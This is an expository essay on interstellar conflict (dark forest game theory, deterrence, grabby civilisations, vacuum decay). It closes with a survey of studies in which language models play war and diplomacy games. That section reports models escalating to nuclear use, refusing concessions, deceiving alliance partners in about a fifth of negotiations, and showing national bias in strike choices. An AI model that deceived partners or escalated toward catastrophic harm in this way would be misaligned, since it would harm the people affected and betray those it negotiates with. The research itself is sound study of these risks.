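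Satellites are already a small example of safety in numbers. Inkstick's *With Starlink, Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* argues that constellations of thousands of satellites are shifting the advantage in orbit towards defence.

Dispersal slows communication, however. Signals between scattered habitats could take years, and minds that need fast communication between their parts work best when packed close together. A civilisation also cannot wait for an attack before it disperses, because a laser gives no warning. One that expects peace may therefore stay concentrated, which would make an attack worthwhile.

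### Where the attacker does better

The futurist Anders Sandberg says in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilizations age* (2023), that the balance between attack and defence depends on scale. In Earth orbit, lasers, missiles and debris are all dangerous because everything is close together, but someone on Mars would have months to avoid a missile from Earth. The table shows how the attacker's problems grow with distance.

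| Distance to target | Age of information when a laser beam arrives | How far a 1 km/s change could move the target | Maximum warning of a projectile at 90% of light speed | Width of laser needed for a 100 km spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 AU | 17 minutes | 1,000 km | 55 seconds | 2 metres |
| 4 light years | 8 years | 1.7 AU | 5 months | 460 km |
| 1,000 light years | 2,000 years | 420 AU | 111 years | 115,000 km |
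| 2.5 million light years | 5 million years | 17 light years | 280,000 years | 1.9 AU |

A thousand stars like the Sun could light up the whole area where a target 4 light years away might be, at about 1,400 times the intensity of sunlight on Earth. Moving at random therefore gives much less protection between neighbouring stars. Millidge thought attack and defence would be much more evenly balanced between neighbouring solar systems, or between factions sharing a galaxy, though he still expected the defender to have a small advantage. Rival AIs on one planet are closer still, and his argument gives no reason to think they would be safe from each other.

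Young civilisations are also vulnerable. Wiblin points out that humanity lives on one planet whose orbit an enemy could predict far into the future. He takes our survival as good evidence that no galaxy-wide civilisation nearby wants to eliminate us. But an observer in Andromeda now sees Earth as it was 2.5 million years ago, when our ancestors were making simple stone tools. Our survival is therefore evidence against civilisations that destroy any planet with life, but not against distant ones that wait for signs of technology.

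The same delay protects young civilisations from distant enemies. If Andromeda's inhabitants fire a laser when they first see our cities, the beam will arrive about five million years after we built them. Wiblin expects a civilisation to settle its galaxy in a few million years, so our descendants might have dispersed by then. Unless distant attackers strike before they see any technology, the greater danger comes from nearby rivals, which can spot and reach a young civilisation while it is still weak.

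Assuming two equal sides limits the conclusion. The critique overstates the problem by calling the argument circular, since equal strength does not by itself imply that defence takes fewer resources than attack. But a civilisation with a thousand galaxies could use a thousand times the resources of a victim with one galaxy, and several civilisations could attack together. Even that might not be enough if deflecting a projectile takes only a millionth of the energy needed to launch it, but it would give the attackers many more chances to overwhelm the victim's sensors.

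Finally, some civilisations may be willing to attack even if they would lose more resources than they gained. As Wiblin notes, a civilisation that wants as many paperclips as possible would get more by staying at home. But one that values its neighbour's destruction might bombard it indefinitely, even with no hope of conquest. Sandberg gives the example of a civilisation that cares only about reducing suffering and wants to take resources from a neighbour whose way of life causes pain. Such an attacker might achieve more by bargaining, since the neighbour could agree to cause less pain in return for peace. Wiblin adds that a long bombardment would be visible across the universe and might bring in other civilisations.

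### Ways around the defences

Millidge considered only physical attacks, not diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks or persuasion. Through diplomacy, threatened galaxies might agree to defend each other, but attackers might also form an alliance. Sending a question from the Milky Way to Andromeda and getting an answer would take five million years.

A message travels as fast as a laser beam and does not have to hit a particular habitat. If it persuaded some defenders to change sides, or carried software that took over their computers, the attacker would gain allies inside the galaxy without sending ships. Millidge expected advanced civilisations to be good at resisting this, partly because cryptography has so far favoured defenders. He also assumed that each civilisation would remain united. But a civilisation might split into many factions if its messages took tens of thousands of years to cross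 the galaxy. The main danger would then come from within the galaxy, where shorter distances make attack easier.

New physics could overturn the argument. If anything could travel faster than light, the attacker might see its targets' current positions and strike before they moved. But the defender might also learn of the attack sooner, so we cannot say which side would benefit more.

### Catastrophes that spread by themselves

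Jordan Stone, a researcher at Imperial College London, argued in 2025 that conflicts between star systems would eventually favour the attacker, because destructive technology would become too powerful for any defence. His main example was *vacuum decay*. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If some event pushed one small region into a lower state, the change would spread outwards at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Its victims would have no warning, and spreading out or moving randomly would not protect them.

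Nobody knows whether vacuum decay is possible. Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, surveyed physicists about whether it could happen and whether technology could cause it. Their summary, *Vacuum Decay*, reports that the 20 experts gave an average probability of 46 per cent that space is in an unstable state that could decay. One group gave estimates between 0 and 10 per cent, another gave 50, and a third gave between 70 and 95. Even if space is unstable, triggering the decay might be beyond any civilisation.

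If a single star system could trigger it, settling more systems would increase the danger. Suppose 100 billion independent systems each have a one-in-a-trillion chance of triggering it in any century. The chance that at least one does is then about 10 per cent per century. The risk would be much lower if the systems shared reliable safeguards, or if triggering the change took the energy of a whole galaxy.

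Stone now thinks that ordinary war in space favours the defender, though he still worries about vacuum decay. The two views are compatible. Millidge asked whether a civilisation can keep what it has when others want to take it, and vacuum decay gives nobody any territory. It would therefore appeal only to a faction that wanted to destroy everything or had nothing left to lose, though it could also happen by accident.

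But if nobody can defeat a well-defended galaxy, nobody can force its inhabitants to abandon a reckless experiment. Other civilisations would have to persuade them, pay them or move out of reach. Sandberg calls even vacuum decay "only a local problem", because the universe is expanding and the most distant galaxies are receding too fast for the destruction ever to reach them. Andromeda and the Milky Way, however, are close enough that vacuum decay starting in either galaxy would destroy both.

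## Civilisations that meet as strangers

Distance protects a civilisation that has spread across a galaxy, but a young one lives on a planet whose position anyone can predict. Any neighbours a few hundred light years away would share no history or language with it, and it would wait centuries for a reply to a question. According to the best-known argument about such neighbours, each should destroy the other on sight.

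### The dark forest argument

The argument comes from *The Dark Forest* (2008), a novel by the Chinese writer Liu Cixin. It compares the universe to a forest full of hidden hunters, each of whom shoots anything that gives itself away. The premises are roughly these:

1. Every civilisation puts its own survival first.
2. Civilisations keep growing, but the amount of matter in the universe is fixed, so they will eventually compete.
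3. No civilisation can be sure of another's intentions. Even if A and B are both peaceful, A cannot know that B is, or that B knows that A is.
4. Technology can leap forward, so a neighbour that is harmless today may be dangerous before anyone can check again.

The novel concludes that a civilisation should hide, and attack any others it detects. Such behaviour would also explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations.

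Human history gives the fourth premise some support, since people went from hunting and gathering to launching probes out of the solar system in about 10,000 years. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) points out that travellers approaching Earth at very nearly the speed of light could see that whole history pass in less than a year.

But the four premises do not lead to the conclusion by themselves, because A also has to compare the danger of leaving B alone with the danger of attacking it. If A thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that B would one day destroy it, striking is safer only if it leaves A with a smaller risk than that. In the novel it usually does, because the weapons take few resources to use, nearly always work and are hard to trace.

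### What the formal versions assume

*First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) examines sixteen works on whether to strike first, nine of them about civilisations in space. Ten of the sixteen assume that everyone who could affect the outcome is already known.

One of the ten, by Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), uses a two-player game about the United States and the Soviet Union. As Dam describes it, both peace and war are equilibria in this game, but war is *risk-dominant*, meaning that attacking is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to attack or hold back. Two superpowers could reach the peaceful equilibrium by talking. Humans and aliens might not be able to, so attacking first would be safer, although Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis add that this conclusion might be premature. The result holds only if the two sides cannot communicate and no one else is present.

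Kuusela and Roy (2024), in *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, tested the premise about intentions in a simulation. Two civilisations develop at different speeds, and each can attack, hide or do nothing. In one scenario the weaker civilisation may soon overtake the stronger. If attacking carried no penalty for the stronger civilisation, it always attacked. If it had moral qualms that made attacking a tenth as bad as being destroyed, it never attacked a rational rival that it knew had the same qualms. But when it thought there was an even chance that the rival had none, it attacked in up to 23 per cent of runs. That figure is very uncertain, with a margin of error of almost 25 percentage points, but it suggests that doubt about a rival's qualms can be enough to make a well-meaning civilisation attack.

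Kuusela and Roy assume that attacks arrive instantly and always destroy a weaker target. They also assume that everyone's location is known, so nobody can strike from hiding.

Navarro and Pereau (2026), in *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy*, turn Liu's trilogy into a series of games, which Dam summarises. In one, hiding is always the best choice, because under its rules someone will destroy any civilisation that reveals its position. Another is a *volunteer's dilemma*, in which every hunter wants the target gone but would rather someone else fired. Suppose a hunter loses a tenth as much by firing as it gains from the target's destruction. In the equilibrium where all hunters use the same strategy, each of two hunters fires 90 per cent of the time, and the target has a 1 per cent chance of surviving. With a hundred hunters, each has more reason to leave the shot to others and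 fires only about 2 per cent of the time, but the target's chance of surviving is still only about 10 per cent. These figures assume that a shot always works and that firing puts the hunter in no greater danger.

### Failed strikes and hidden witnesses

Suppose B will destroy A if B survives A's strike, and each civilisation watching has a 1 per cent chance of tracing the strike to A and destroying it. The table shows A's risk of being destroyed if it strikes.

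| Chance that the strike fails | Witnesses | A's risk of destruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 10% | 0 | 10% |
| 1% | 3 | 4% |
| 0% | 10 | 10% |

If leaving B alone carries a 5 per cent risk, A does better by striking in the first and third cases and holding back in the other two. With ten witnesses, striking is a bad choice even if A's weapon is perfect.

According to Dam, Yu (2015) uses this reasoning to revise the dark forest rule. A hunter who shoots a child may attract more dangerous hunters looking for the shooter, so the safest course is to hide without shooting. *Why Hobbes' State of Nature Is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game* describes the same danger for people living without a government, where someone who attacks first marks herself out as the person to eliminate.

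Dam calculates how uncertain a civilisation can be about unseen witnesses before striking stops being its better option. In one example, civilisation A knows that its neighbour will keep attacking. A has a 90 per cent chance of surviving any period in which nobody attacks it. Its own strikes succeed 90 per cent of the time, and its neighbour's succeed 99 per cent of the time. Over three periods, A expects to be alive at the start of 2.63 of them if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing.

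Now suppose there may be others that A has not detected, which might attack A, help it or attack the neighbour. If A knows nothing about how they would react, striking is sure to remain the better choice only if A thinks the chance that any of them will act is at most 44.5 per cent. Over about 200 periods, this limit falls to 3.9 per cent. The limit is higher when the witnesses are far away, because they respond later. Over seven periods, it is 40 per cent if a response can arrive almost at once and 77 per cent if it takes five periods.

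If the chance is higher than this, striking can still be right, depending on what A believes about the witnesses. Arguments for doing nothing also depend on those beliefs. Witnesses can even make a strike safer. In another of Dam's examples, a strike reveals A to a weak attacker, which attacks first. That slightly lowers the chance that a strong attacker would find A still alive, so the strong attacker chooses another target. On average, A survives to the start of 4.87 of seven periods, compared with 1.97 if it does nothing.

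Jebari and Asker (2024), whom Dam also discusses, argue that if we detected one civilisation nearby, there would probably be many more we hadn't seen. They find this reassuring because none has attacked us, so something must be holding them back. Like Wiblin's argument from our survival, theirs does not rule out distant civilisations that attack only when they detect technology.

### The case from nuclear deterrence

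The fullest argument against the dark forest is by Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, which draws on the Cold War to argue that unprovoked attacks between civilisations would be rare. ("MAD" is mutual assured destruction.)

The attacker's first problem is old information. Even if our galaxy contained a million evenly spread civilisations, they would be about 200 light years apart on average, so an attacker's information would be at least 400 years old by the time its weapons arrived. Korhonen expects that humanity will need only one or two centuries to settle permanently beyond Earth, and it would be hard to find and destroy every settlement. The dark forest's fourth premise, that technology can advance suddenly, therefore counts against its conclusion, because the target may advance while the weapon is on its way.

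A few survivors may make the attack pointless. Korhonen calculates that 5,000 people growing in number by 1 per cent a year could become seven billion in a little over 700 years. The correct figure is about 1,400 years, which is still a short respite for a civilisation that wanted permanent safety. The attack would also give the survivors a reason for revenge.

The attacker cannot be sure how strong its target is, either. A sixteenth-century captain who saw yachts off a modern beach might conclude from their sails that his warship had nothing to fear. An advanced civilisation might even imitate a primitive one to lure aggressors into revealing themselves. Finally, other civilisations might see the attack and decide they did not want such a neighbour. The most likely witnesses are the victim's colonies or the attacker's.

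Korhonen combines these problems in a formula:

chance of punishment = 1 − (*I* × *H* × *D* × *N*)

Here *I* is the chance that the attacker has identified everything it needs to hit, *H* that it hits those targets hard enough, *D* that this permanently destroys the victim's ability to retaliate, and *N* that nobody else steps in. The chance of punishment is 18.5 per cent if each of these is 95 per cent, and 34 per cent if each is 90 per cent.

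These numbers depend on the four chances being independent. If the same good intelligence made all four succeed together, the chance of punishment could be as low as 5 per cent in the first case. The formula also leaves out the danger of doing nothing. Korhonen suggests that the threat of losing between 1 and 10 per cent of everything is enough to deter a nuclear power. But an 18.5 per cent chance of losing a tenth of everything is an average loss of about 2 per cent. A civilisation that believed it had a 5 per cent chance of being annihilated if it left its neighbour alone would still lose less on average by attacking. Korhonen's case is therefore strongest if retaliation would be devastating, or if most neighbours are unlikely ever to attack.

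### Where the Cold War comparison is weak

The Americans and Soviets knew where each other's cities were, could talk, and had similar technology, but alien civilisations might differ in age by a billion years or more. Korhonen argues that a civilisation too advanced to be harmed has no reason to attack, while one that has something to fear from its neighbour must also fear retaliation. This argument applies to attacks made for safety, but not to a civilisation that considers destroying others a sacred duty, as Korhonen acknowledges. It also doesn't address a civilisation that is safe today but worries about what its neighbour will become.

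Korhonen compares aliens who might be listening to us now to the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons and expected to lose that advantage. But the Americans had no nuclear retaliation to fear then, so something else must have held them back. Korhonen mentions moral doubts, political difficulties and a force too small to be sure of success. Only the last would clearly apply to aliens. Even in 1954, a study group working for the American military chiefs proposed provoking a war before the Soviet arsenal grew too dangerous.

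Other differences make interstellar deterrence safer than deterrence was on Earth. When weapons take decades or centuries to arrive, civilisations have no reason to keep forces ready to fire within minutes, so accidents are less likely. A civilisation would also have few scruples about retaliating against an enemy that had tried to exterminate it.

Korhonen thinks sending messages to aliens is fairly safe, but worries more about sending probes. A one-tonne probe travelling at half the speed of light carries about half as much energy as all the world's nuclear weapons. If it accidentally hit a planet whose inhabitants were hiding, they might take it for an attack.

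### Civilisations that expand until they meet

The dark forest hypothesis assumes that civilisations are close together and hide. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) describes a universe in which the important ones are far apart and easy to see. The paper calls a civilisation *grabby* if it expands steadily, visibly changes the space it controls and stops only when it meets another grabby civilisation.

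Hanson and colleagues try to explain why humanity appeared so early. If evolution has to pass through *n* very unlikely steps to produce a civilisation, the chance that one has appeared by a given time is proportional to that time raised to the power *n*. With six such steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Many stars will last far longer than the Sun, so most civilisations ought to appear long after ours. Hanson and colleagues propose that grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, so any civilisation that arises in empty space, as ours did, has to do so before then.

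Their model has only three unknowns. They estimate the number of unlikely steps from the history of life on Earth, and the rate at which grabby civilisations appear by assuming that we appeared at a typical time. They infer the speed of expansion from our empty sky. If these civilisations spread slowly, we should see their huge territories. The faster they spread, the more likely it is that any close enough for us to see would already have reached Earth and prevented us from evolving. If they spread faster than about three-quarters of the speed of light, a civilisation like ours would more likely than not see an empty sky. Hanson and colleagues conclude that the speed is probably more than half the speed of light.

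The model gives these estimates:

| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Share of the universe already under grabby control | 40–50% |
| Galaxies each civilisation will eventually control | 100,000 to 30 million |
| Time until our descendants could meet one | 200 million to 2 billion years |

The estimates depend on our being early, and we may not be if, as some astronomers think, planets around small, long-lived stars are unsuitable for life. But if the model is roughly right, our failure to detect other civilisations is not evidence that they are hiding.

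Grabby civilisations would still be strangers when they met. Suppose two arise at the same time, a billion light years apart, and both expand at half the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, they meet after a billion years. Observers at each frontier first see the other civilisation's home about 670 million years after the start, as it was at that civilisation's birth. The frontiers are then 330 million light years apart, and the gap shrinks by two-thirds while each message is in flight. If each side waits for a reply before it sends again, they can exchange only about 18 messages before their frontiers are a light year apart.

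### An arms race against someone unseen

The economist Robin Hanson and his colleagues assume nothing about what happens after civilisations meet. The civilisations might fight or keep a peaceful border. Hanson took up the question in his essay *An Alien War Nightmare* (2022), which *Our Future* reprints.

Both civilisations would probably have reached the limits of technology by the time they met, so neither would have better weapons. Each would keep anything valuable moving unpredictably to avoid long-range attack. The side with more resources nearby would therefore win a battle.

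The border between two civilisations might therefore not matter much. If a shared origin does not help regions cooperate, a region at the border has as much to fear from neighbouring regions of its own civilisation as from the aliens. Every region would guard against all its neighbours, and fighting would be no more common at the border than within either civilisation.

If a shared origin does help, each civilisation can tax its peaceful interior and send the proceeds to the border. If one side sends much more than the other, the outcome of a war may be so obvious that the weaker side flees or surrenders without fighting, and the stronger side keeps advancing. Each civilisation would have to prepare for this long before it knew anything about its neighbour. Hanson thinks that five conditions together could lead civilisations to waste much, perhaps most, of what they own.

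| Condition | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Civilisations plan for the very distant future | They do not prepare for a war billions of years away |
| They can move military resources quickly and cheaply, but cannot easily return them to civilian use | Only regions near the border can help, or both sides recover their spending after a peaceful meeting |
| Defence has only a small advantage over attack | A modest garrison is enough |
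| Governments can tax the interior to supply the border | Interior regions keep their wealth |
| Governments cannot stop their own side from fleeing or surrendering | The attacker has to fight for every region, which slows it down |

The speed at which material can be moved limits how much of a civilisation can supply its border. Hanson thinks it may take enormous resources to move large amounts of material faster than about 2 per cent of the speed of light. The frontier can advance much faster, because tiny seeds can grow into whole settlements from local material, but an army has to be moved in bulk. In a civilisation with a radius of 500 million light years, only the outer 12 per cent of the territory could get supplies to the border within a billion years at 2 per cent of the speed of light. At half the speed of light, all of it could.

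The third condition fails if attacks between galaxies are as wasteful as Millidge argued. The last two conditions are in tension, because a government that can tax a billion light years of territory might also be able to make its garrisons stand and fight.

Unless armies can move faster than 2 per cent of light speed, a large civilisation has less to fear from a neighbour than Hanson's essay implies. Hanson suggests that an advance at that speed could conquer a whole civilisation in the 100 billion years or so before the expansion of the universe cuts galaxy clusters off from each other. But the expansion also carries targets away from the attacker. Light that sets out today can never reach a galaxy now more than about 17 billion light years away, and a force at 2 per cent of light speed can cover only 2 per cent of that distance, or about 330 million light years. Size estimates by Hanson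 and colleagues imply territories roughly 450 million to 3 billion light years across, so one neighbour could take most of the smallest civilisation but only a few per cent of the largest.

Where the conditions hold, civilisations can use up much of their wealth out of fear, without any war. Suppose two civilisations each have 100 units of resources and neither wants the other's territory. Building a border force uses up 60 units and leaves a civilisation with 40, whatever its neighbour is like. An unarmed civilisation keeps all 100 units unless its neighbour is armed and hostile, in which case it loses everything. It will therefore arm if it thinks the neighbour is more than 60 per cent likely to be armed and hostile. If both sides think so, each will have wasted 60 units by the time they meet and find that neither wanted to fight. If a force used up only 20 units, they would build one at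 any likelihood above 20 per cent.

These two civilisations must decide whether to arm before they can see each other, whereas rivals on one planet can watch each other and agree to stop. By the time the two learn the truth about each other, they cannot turn the weapons back into anything useful.

A third civilisation makes matters worse. Where three territories meet, any two civilisations could join against the third and divide what they took, even if all three had equal forces. As the allies advanced, they would partly surround their victim, gaining a further advantage. Hanson expects civilisations to try to seem alike, so that others will choose them as allies. A civilisation with unusual values might therefore hide them, which would make its intentions even harder to read.

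### Quiet mediators

A civilisation that never expands could still help those that do. In a 2021 essay, *Non-Grabby Legacies*, Hanson notes that an expanding civilisation will want to know what other aliens are like, and that the quiet civilisations it comes across will be its main evidence. Two expanding civilisations might both receive messages from dozens of the same quiet ones before they meet. The quiet civilisations could use these messages to suggest a border or how to behave on first contact, giving both sides a focal point that neither had proposed. The messages could also reduce the suspicion that leads both sides to arm.

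Both sides would have to believe the mediator. Hanson suggests a quiet civilisation could make its messages more credible by sacrificing something to send them, though it is unclear what sacrifice would prove that the civilisation was being honest in a prediction about strangers.

There may also be too few mediators. Hanson and colleagues estimate that a civilisation like ours should expect to see even one active quiet civilisation in the sky only if more than a thousand quiet ones arise for every grabby one, assuming each quiet one lasts a million years. A mediator between civilisations that meet a billion years from now would have to last much longer, or leave behind a transmitter that did.

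### A galaxy held by destroyer probes

Some writers suggest that we see no sign of alien civilisations because of *berserkers*, self-copying probes that destroy any civilisation they find. The novelist Charles Stross describes a version in which one malicious civilisation launches a single probe, and its copies keep the galaxy empty for as long as stars shine.

In *Beware General Visible Prey* (2015), Hanson argues that this arrangement would be unstable. A probe that only watches and destroys leaves most of the matter around it unused. A group of probes that seemed to control a large enough region could gain by switching to rapid growth. Rival probes might crush the first few attempts, but a group that succeeded would have far more resources than its rivals, and they could hardly stop it from expanding to take over the galaxy.

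The probes' designers might never have given them the option to switch, but Hanson thinks this unlikely. Copying errors could also cause the change, since a probe that lost its instruction to stay small would soon outnumber the rest. None of this would help a young civilisation that the probes had already found. But astronomers would notice a galaxy full of rapidly growing machines much more easily than one full of silent hunters, so berserkers are a poor explanation for why the sky looks empty.

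## How language models behave in simulated conflicts

Researchers can put AI systems in charge of rival powers in a game and record what they do. Most of these experiments use language models, which learn to produce text from huge amounts of human writing. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which one model at a time played all eight nations of an imaginary world. The nations could negotiate, arm or attack. All five models tested tended towards arms races and escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a nation used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, the only one without the usual training to be helpful and avoid harm, was the most prone to severe actions. Those models are now obsolete, but researchers have since run experiments on many of the same questions.

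### Nuclear crises between two models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced a non-binding intention and privately chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, an accident replaced a side's choice with a more violent one, and the opponent could not tell that it was unintended.

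At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. The table shows how often each model reached each level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

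Gemini deliberately chose all-out war in one game. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme choice, which is the danger of brinkmanship. The models treated the first use of nuclear weapons as a distinct step, but they usually held back only from all-out war, a much higher threshold.

Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model chose was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. Threats also produced little restraint. After one side took a nuclear-level action, its opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

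GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, and it lost all four of those it played against other models. When games had a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in every one and won six of its eight against other models. This is roughly what theory predicts, since a side that is about to lose for good has little reason to hold back. But Payne warns that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, which could explain some of the change.

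Some of the behaviour may also have come from the models' instructions. Payne calls Gemini a "madman" that cultivated a reputation for unpredictability, but the instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable. In every game about a rising and a declining power, the models reasoned about acting before the balance shifted, much as the theory of preventive war predicts. But according to Claude, its instructions included the words "this opportunity may not come again".

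League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected similar escalation in their game but did not find it at first. Two nuclear-armed nations, Red and Blue, had a long-running border dispute. The models playing them set their own aims and could describe any move instead of choosing from a menu. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. Giving Red new tactical nuclear weapons did not lead to war either. But when League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons.

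The goals in a model's instructions may matter more than any general tendency to escalate. Some analysts instead blame the models' training texts, which contain much more about threats and nuclear strategy than about how to calm a crisis. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they say their results cannot settle the question.

### Changing the wording

Small changes in how researchers describe a crisis can change what a model does. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) poses multiple-choice questions about nuclear crises. DeepSeek chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 16 per cent of its answers with plain wording, but in 24 per cent when the questions included phrases about existential stakes and large nuclear payloads. Claude's rate rose only from 9.6 to 10.7 per cent, which could have been chance.

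*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in an imagined dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the wording emphasised coercion, and escalation was less common when it emphasised law and self-determination. Factions made of such models might therefore fight or settle depending on how their instructions were written.

Models may also answer differently when a question is presented as a game. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the last move in a contest in which only their side had nuclear weapons. Several refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine answered when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. A model's choices in a war game and its refusals to answer direct questions are therefore both weak evidence of what it would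 do if it treated the weapons as real.

Most of these experiments use invented countries, which can hide biases about real ones. Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, asked models whether to destroy a missile battery about to kill 1,000 of their own civilians if the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Chinese and in 21 when they came from a fictional country, but never when they were American. It struck 10 times out of 12 when it played the United States against China, and never when it played China against the United States.

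A rival that knew about such a bias could exploit it. But Claude Opus 5.5, from the same company, did not show the pattern, so even a clear result for one current model may not apply to the company's other models.

### What a third player changes

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a much simpler game to test the effects of extra players, messages and a known final round. A single model, either GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet or Gemini, controlled every agent. Each round, every agent either attacked or did nothing, and any attack ended the game. The payoffs followed the prisoner's dilemma, so a lone attacker did best, but everyone did better in peace than if all attacked. Each version of the game was played 80 times, for up to 10 rounds each time.

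| Version | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents, no messages, unknown length | 65% |
| Two agents with messages, unknown length | 42.5% |
| Three agents, no messages, unknown length | 81% |
| Two agents, no messages, both know there are 10 rounds | 100% |

When the agents knew which round would be the last, they could reason backwards from it. No agent had a reason to hold back in round 10, so holding back in round 9 could not secure peace in the next round, and the same reasoning applied to every earlier round. Three-quarters of these wars began in the first round. Factions that expect to deal with each other indefinitely avoid this problem, though earlier models showed that patience can create other problems.

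The increase with three agents is partly due to there being one more agent that might attack. But Sonnet, which never attacked in the basic two-agent version, went to war in 30 per cent of the three-agent games. An attack in this game had no particular target, so the experiment could not show whether two agents would gang up on the third.

Messages between agents reduced war even though they were not binding. Unlike a bare claim of strength, a promise of peace can help if each side would keep the peace as long as the other did. In one game, GPT-5 proposed that any agent planning to attack should announce it one round in advance. Chupilkin allowed messages only between two agents. Among three, messages could also help two of them plot against the third.

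### Alliances, promises and betrayals

Models readily form alliances when a partner can help them win. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a conquest game for four players, each with a secret goal of controlling two regions of a map. The first to reach its goal won. Players could attack, negotiate in private and send each other troops, but nothing enforced their deals. They ran over 1,100 games, some against people, with six models from the Gemini, Grok and GPT families.

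In the games that matched the human ones, the models reached a deal in 94 per cent of their negotiations and kept about 70 per cent of their agreements, compared with 65 per cent for people. Judging by their private reasoning, the models sent deceptive messages in about 20 per cent of negotiations. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest players, deceived its partners in 31 per cent of negotiations but kept 78 per cent of its agreements, both higher than the average for the models.

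In other games, a model that could not negotiate won 12 per cent of the time instead of 22, while one instructed to deceive when necessary won 33 per cent. Only one player could win, so an alliance was worth keeping only until betrayal offered a greater advantage.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) examined older models in the board game Diplomacy, in which seven powers compete for Europe and rely on promises they can break. Each model tested played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model. The other powers typically became less friendly as a player's army grew, as balance-of-power theory would predict. But OpenAI's o3 built a large army while staying on good terms with its neighbours, so a skilful diplomat may be able to delay a coalition against it. These were changes only in declared attitudes, so they do not show that the other powers joined forces.

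The models in this study were often too passive to play well. One small model ordered its units to hold their positions 59 per cent of the time. That rate fell to 24 per cent after the researchers rewrote the instructions to say that holding never wins. How aggressive language models appear therefore depends on the game. Some models that escalate to nuclear weapons in a two-sided crisis may come from the same families as models that mostly hold their positions in a game with many players.

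In *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chan, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.6 played all seven states in a version of Diplomacy set in ancient China. Over 61 games, about 70 per cent of pairs of states formed cooperative ties. Han, the smallest and weakest state, kept at least 96 per cent of its promises of peace, but its neighbours could still profit from conquering it. It never won, and it survived to the end in only 16 of the 41 games for which Chan compares survival.

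Chan also varied Han's instructions, for example by having it consult tarot cards before each move. Different states then tended to win, though Han still lost. The expansionist state of Qin won five of the ten tarot games and one of the eleven ordinary ones. But Chan ran each version as a single series of games, and the agents remembered lessons from earlier games, so a few chance events at the start could have shaped the rest of the series.

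### Societies that fail without a war

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) gave each group of ten agents a simulated town to run for 15 days. The agents could trade, talk, steal, punch each other and burn buildings, though the rules forbade crime. They could also vote on proposals, and the software carried out any that won 70 per cent of the vote. The researchers tested five versions that differed only in the models used. They ran each version several times and report one representative run of each.

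| Model running the agents | Violence | Survivors out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Extreme | 10 |
| A mixture of all four models | Medium | 3 |
| GPT-5-mini | Low | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Extreme | 0 |

Agents died when they ran out of energy or when the others voted to remove them, so less violent groups did not necessarily survive better. Gemini's agents committed crimes throughout and all survived, whereas the GPT-5-mini agents hardly harmed each other but failed to coordinate and all died.

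These agents were individuals sharing a town rather than rival powers, and they did not live in anarchy, because the software enforced their votes. The collapse of two of the towns is more striking for that reason, since their agents could make binding decisions but failed to use that ability well. Some models also behaved differently in the mixed town than among their own copies, so testing one model by itself may reveal little about how a world of many different AI factions would turn out.

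### Would the models settle?

Few of these games test whether models settle when a bargaining range exists, because in many of them only victory counts. If a model gets 1 point for winning and nothing otherwise, damage doesn't lower its score, and holding half the territory earns no more than holding none. No settlement can then leave both sides better off than fighting.

*Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) ran 54 one-on-one matches among 15 models, in which a player won by destroying the enemy's base. The models could propose ceasefires and sent many messages, but they almost never made a deal. Rational players should behave this way when one side's win is the other's loss.

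In Liang (2026), *A Robot is Sprinting Towards You*, eleven models fought 30 battles to be the last survivor. Grok 4.1 Fast won 43 per cent of them, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept proposing alliances and telling its rivals where it was. Claude's approach was a poor way to win this game, but it might have done well in a world where several factions could survive together.

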